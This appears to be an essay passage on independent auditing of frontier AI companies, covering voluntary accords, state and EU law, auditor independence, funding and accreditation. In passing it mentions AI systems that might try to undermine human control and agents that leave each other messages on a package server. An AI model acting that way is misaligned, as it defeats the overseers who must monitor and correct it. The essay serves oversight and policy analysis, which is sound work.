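Both programmes are voluntary, and so is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.) According to Anthropic, the signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Six companies have until 31 December to hire outside auditors: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), they also agreed to set up internal safety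 teams by then, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The companies will therefore choose their auditors a month before the standards are due. This may be reasonable, since an auditor can use the month to learn how a company works, but it also gives each company a chance to agree on a scope that suits it first. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as fulfilling its commitments under the accord, and he finds this plausible. If so, a short pilot whose limits the company largely sets may be enough to meet those commitments.

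American state laws require disclosure more than audits. California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer could apparently comply by saying that none were. In 2024, California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year, but the governor vetoed it. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with legislators, takes much the same approach as SB 53.

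The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, but doesn't require them to hire an auditor. It allows the European Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. The voluntary Code of Practice that accompanies the act is stricter. Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test a model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched for such evaluators and failed to appoint any.

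### Is the knowledge too immature?

The ACM opposed licensing software engineers in 1999, arguing that the field's knowledge was too immature and that a licence would give the public false assurance. Both objections can also be made to licensing AI evaluators.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) makes a version of the first argument, although she works at METR (she was writing in a personal capacity). She argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and that training may have spoiled the existing benchmarks. Companies' claims about these risks are mostly too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, so she considers talk of "auditing" them premature. She thinks companies and outside investigators need to produce and publish far more evidence.

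I think this is a strong argument against licensing individuals now. An exam for evaluators written in early 2024 would probably have covered multiple-choice benchmarks and prompt formatting. A candidate could have got full marks without knowing anything about agents that leave each other messages on a package server. Certifying a model as safe has the same difficulty, because the certifier needs an agreed answer to the question researchers are still arguing about.

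The immaturity of the science is a much weaker argument against other requirements. An auditor doesn't need a mature science of AI risk to find out whether a company ran the test it described, whether customers are using the model it tested, or whether a manager overruled the result. A law could also require auditors to be independent before their methods are settled. It could bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company, make them publish the terms of their access, and require them to tell a regulator when the company withheld something important. Financial auditors already qualify their opinions when a client refuses them evidence, and Brundage and his co-authors want AI auditors to draw similar adverse conclusions.

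Accreditation could likewise cover record-keeping, security and basic statistical competence, while leaving evaluators free to choose their methods. If an accreditor had instead required a budget of 10 million tokens for hacking tests, laboratories would have had a reason to keep using it after AISI found that 100 million gave much higher scores. A rule requiring evaluators to record the budget and say whether performance was still rising would have remained useful after that finding.

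Cotra proposes that evaluators publish as much of their evidence as they can. Other scientists could then judge which evaluators are competent, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones. This could serve some of the purposes of a licensing board without requiring an exam, but it depends on how much the company redacts.

### Would an audit reassure people too much?

Financial auditors have long had trouble with what they call the expectations gap. The public thinks a clean audit means there is no fraud, while the auditor has promised much less. AI audits could easily have the same problem. Some professions wouldn't count an AAL-1 assessment as an audit, but a company that had been through one could truthfully say that independent experts had examined its model and found nothing alarming.

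Gyges (2026) takes the false-assurance objection furthest, answering "No" to the question in the title, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* Gyges argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated someone at a client would normally have to step aside. Gyges suggests that the arrangement looks like an attempt to evade oversight.

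That suspicion is hard to reconcile with the terms Anthropic announced a month later, since a company trying to evade oversight would be unlikely to give up its veto over publication. But the point about authority is sound. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but those examiners are there by law and their agency can order a bank to change what it does, while METR can only publish.

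The paper's main safeguard against false assurance is to print the level and the assumptions on every audit, and to let the conclusion lapse when an assumption fails. In the invented case, the finding of 15% would have lapsed when customers moved to a better harness with ten times the budget. This is a good idea, but frontier developers change their systems constantly, and nobody has agreed which changes are big enough to invalidate an audit. No audit would stay valid for long if every change did, and a company allowed to decide for itself would have an obvious reason to call most changes minor.

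### Who pays, and who is qualified

Companies in other industries usually choose and pay their own auditors. Brundage and his co-authors blame this for repeated failures, and cite Enron and Wirecard as cases where auditors depended on a few large clients. Accountants' rules often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's income. A firm that audited only the six companies in the White House announcement, and earned the same from each, would get almost 17% of its income from each one, which is above both limits. To stay within the 10% limit, it would need at least ten clients paying equal fees, and there may not be ten frontier developers. The paper acknowledges that the firm could take on other kinds of work, or that the limit could be higher.

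METR avoids the problem by relying on donors. According to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic doesn't pay METR, which refuses donations from AI companies and their employees and is funded by individuals, charities and government bodies. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. At the paper's estimate of $1 million or more for an AAL-2 audit, that could pay for dozens, although METR also has research and incident investigations to fund. Transluce is also taking no payment from OpenAI, apart from computing, equipment and workspace. Such evaluators still need the company's permission to return, which it could refuse after a critical report.

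A levy would deal with both kinds of dependence. The American agency that supervises national banks charges them fees and sends its own examiners, so a bank can't choose a lenient one. An AI regulator could similarly collect a fee from each developer and assign the auditor. This would require legislation, and none of the voluntary arrangements is similar. Brundage and his co-authors hoped for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026, and said that at AAL-3 someone other than the company must pay.

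They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board the United States set up after Enron to oversee the accountants of listed companies. This body would inspect audits and could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. They would leave the audits themselves to private firms, because they doubt that most governments could hire enough specialists or keep pace with the technology.

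Private firms have trouble finding specialists too. METR, for example, assesses both Anthropic and OpenAI. Many of the people who understand frontier models best have worked for the companies that build them and still own shares, which can be hard to sell quickly when the company is private. The paper would bar these people from leading an audit of that company but let them help if they disclosed their holdings. Recent employees could advise on narrow technical questions. Large professional firms have plenty of staff and could work with specialist evaluators, as long as one of them took responsibility for the whole audit.

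A shortage of evaluators also makes strict qualifications risky. Under the European code, a company that can't find a qualified independent evaluator may go without one. If a government set the standard so high that only a few dozen people met it, more companies could use that exemption, and fewer models would get outside testing.
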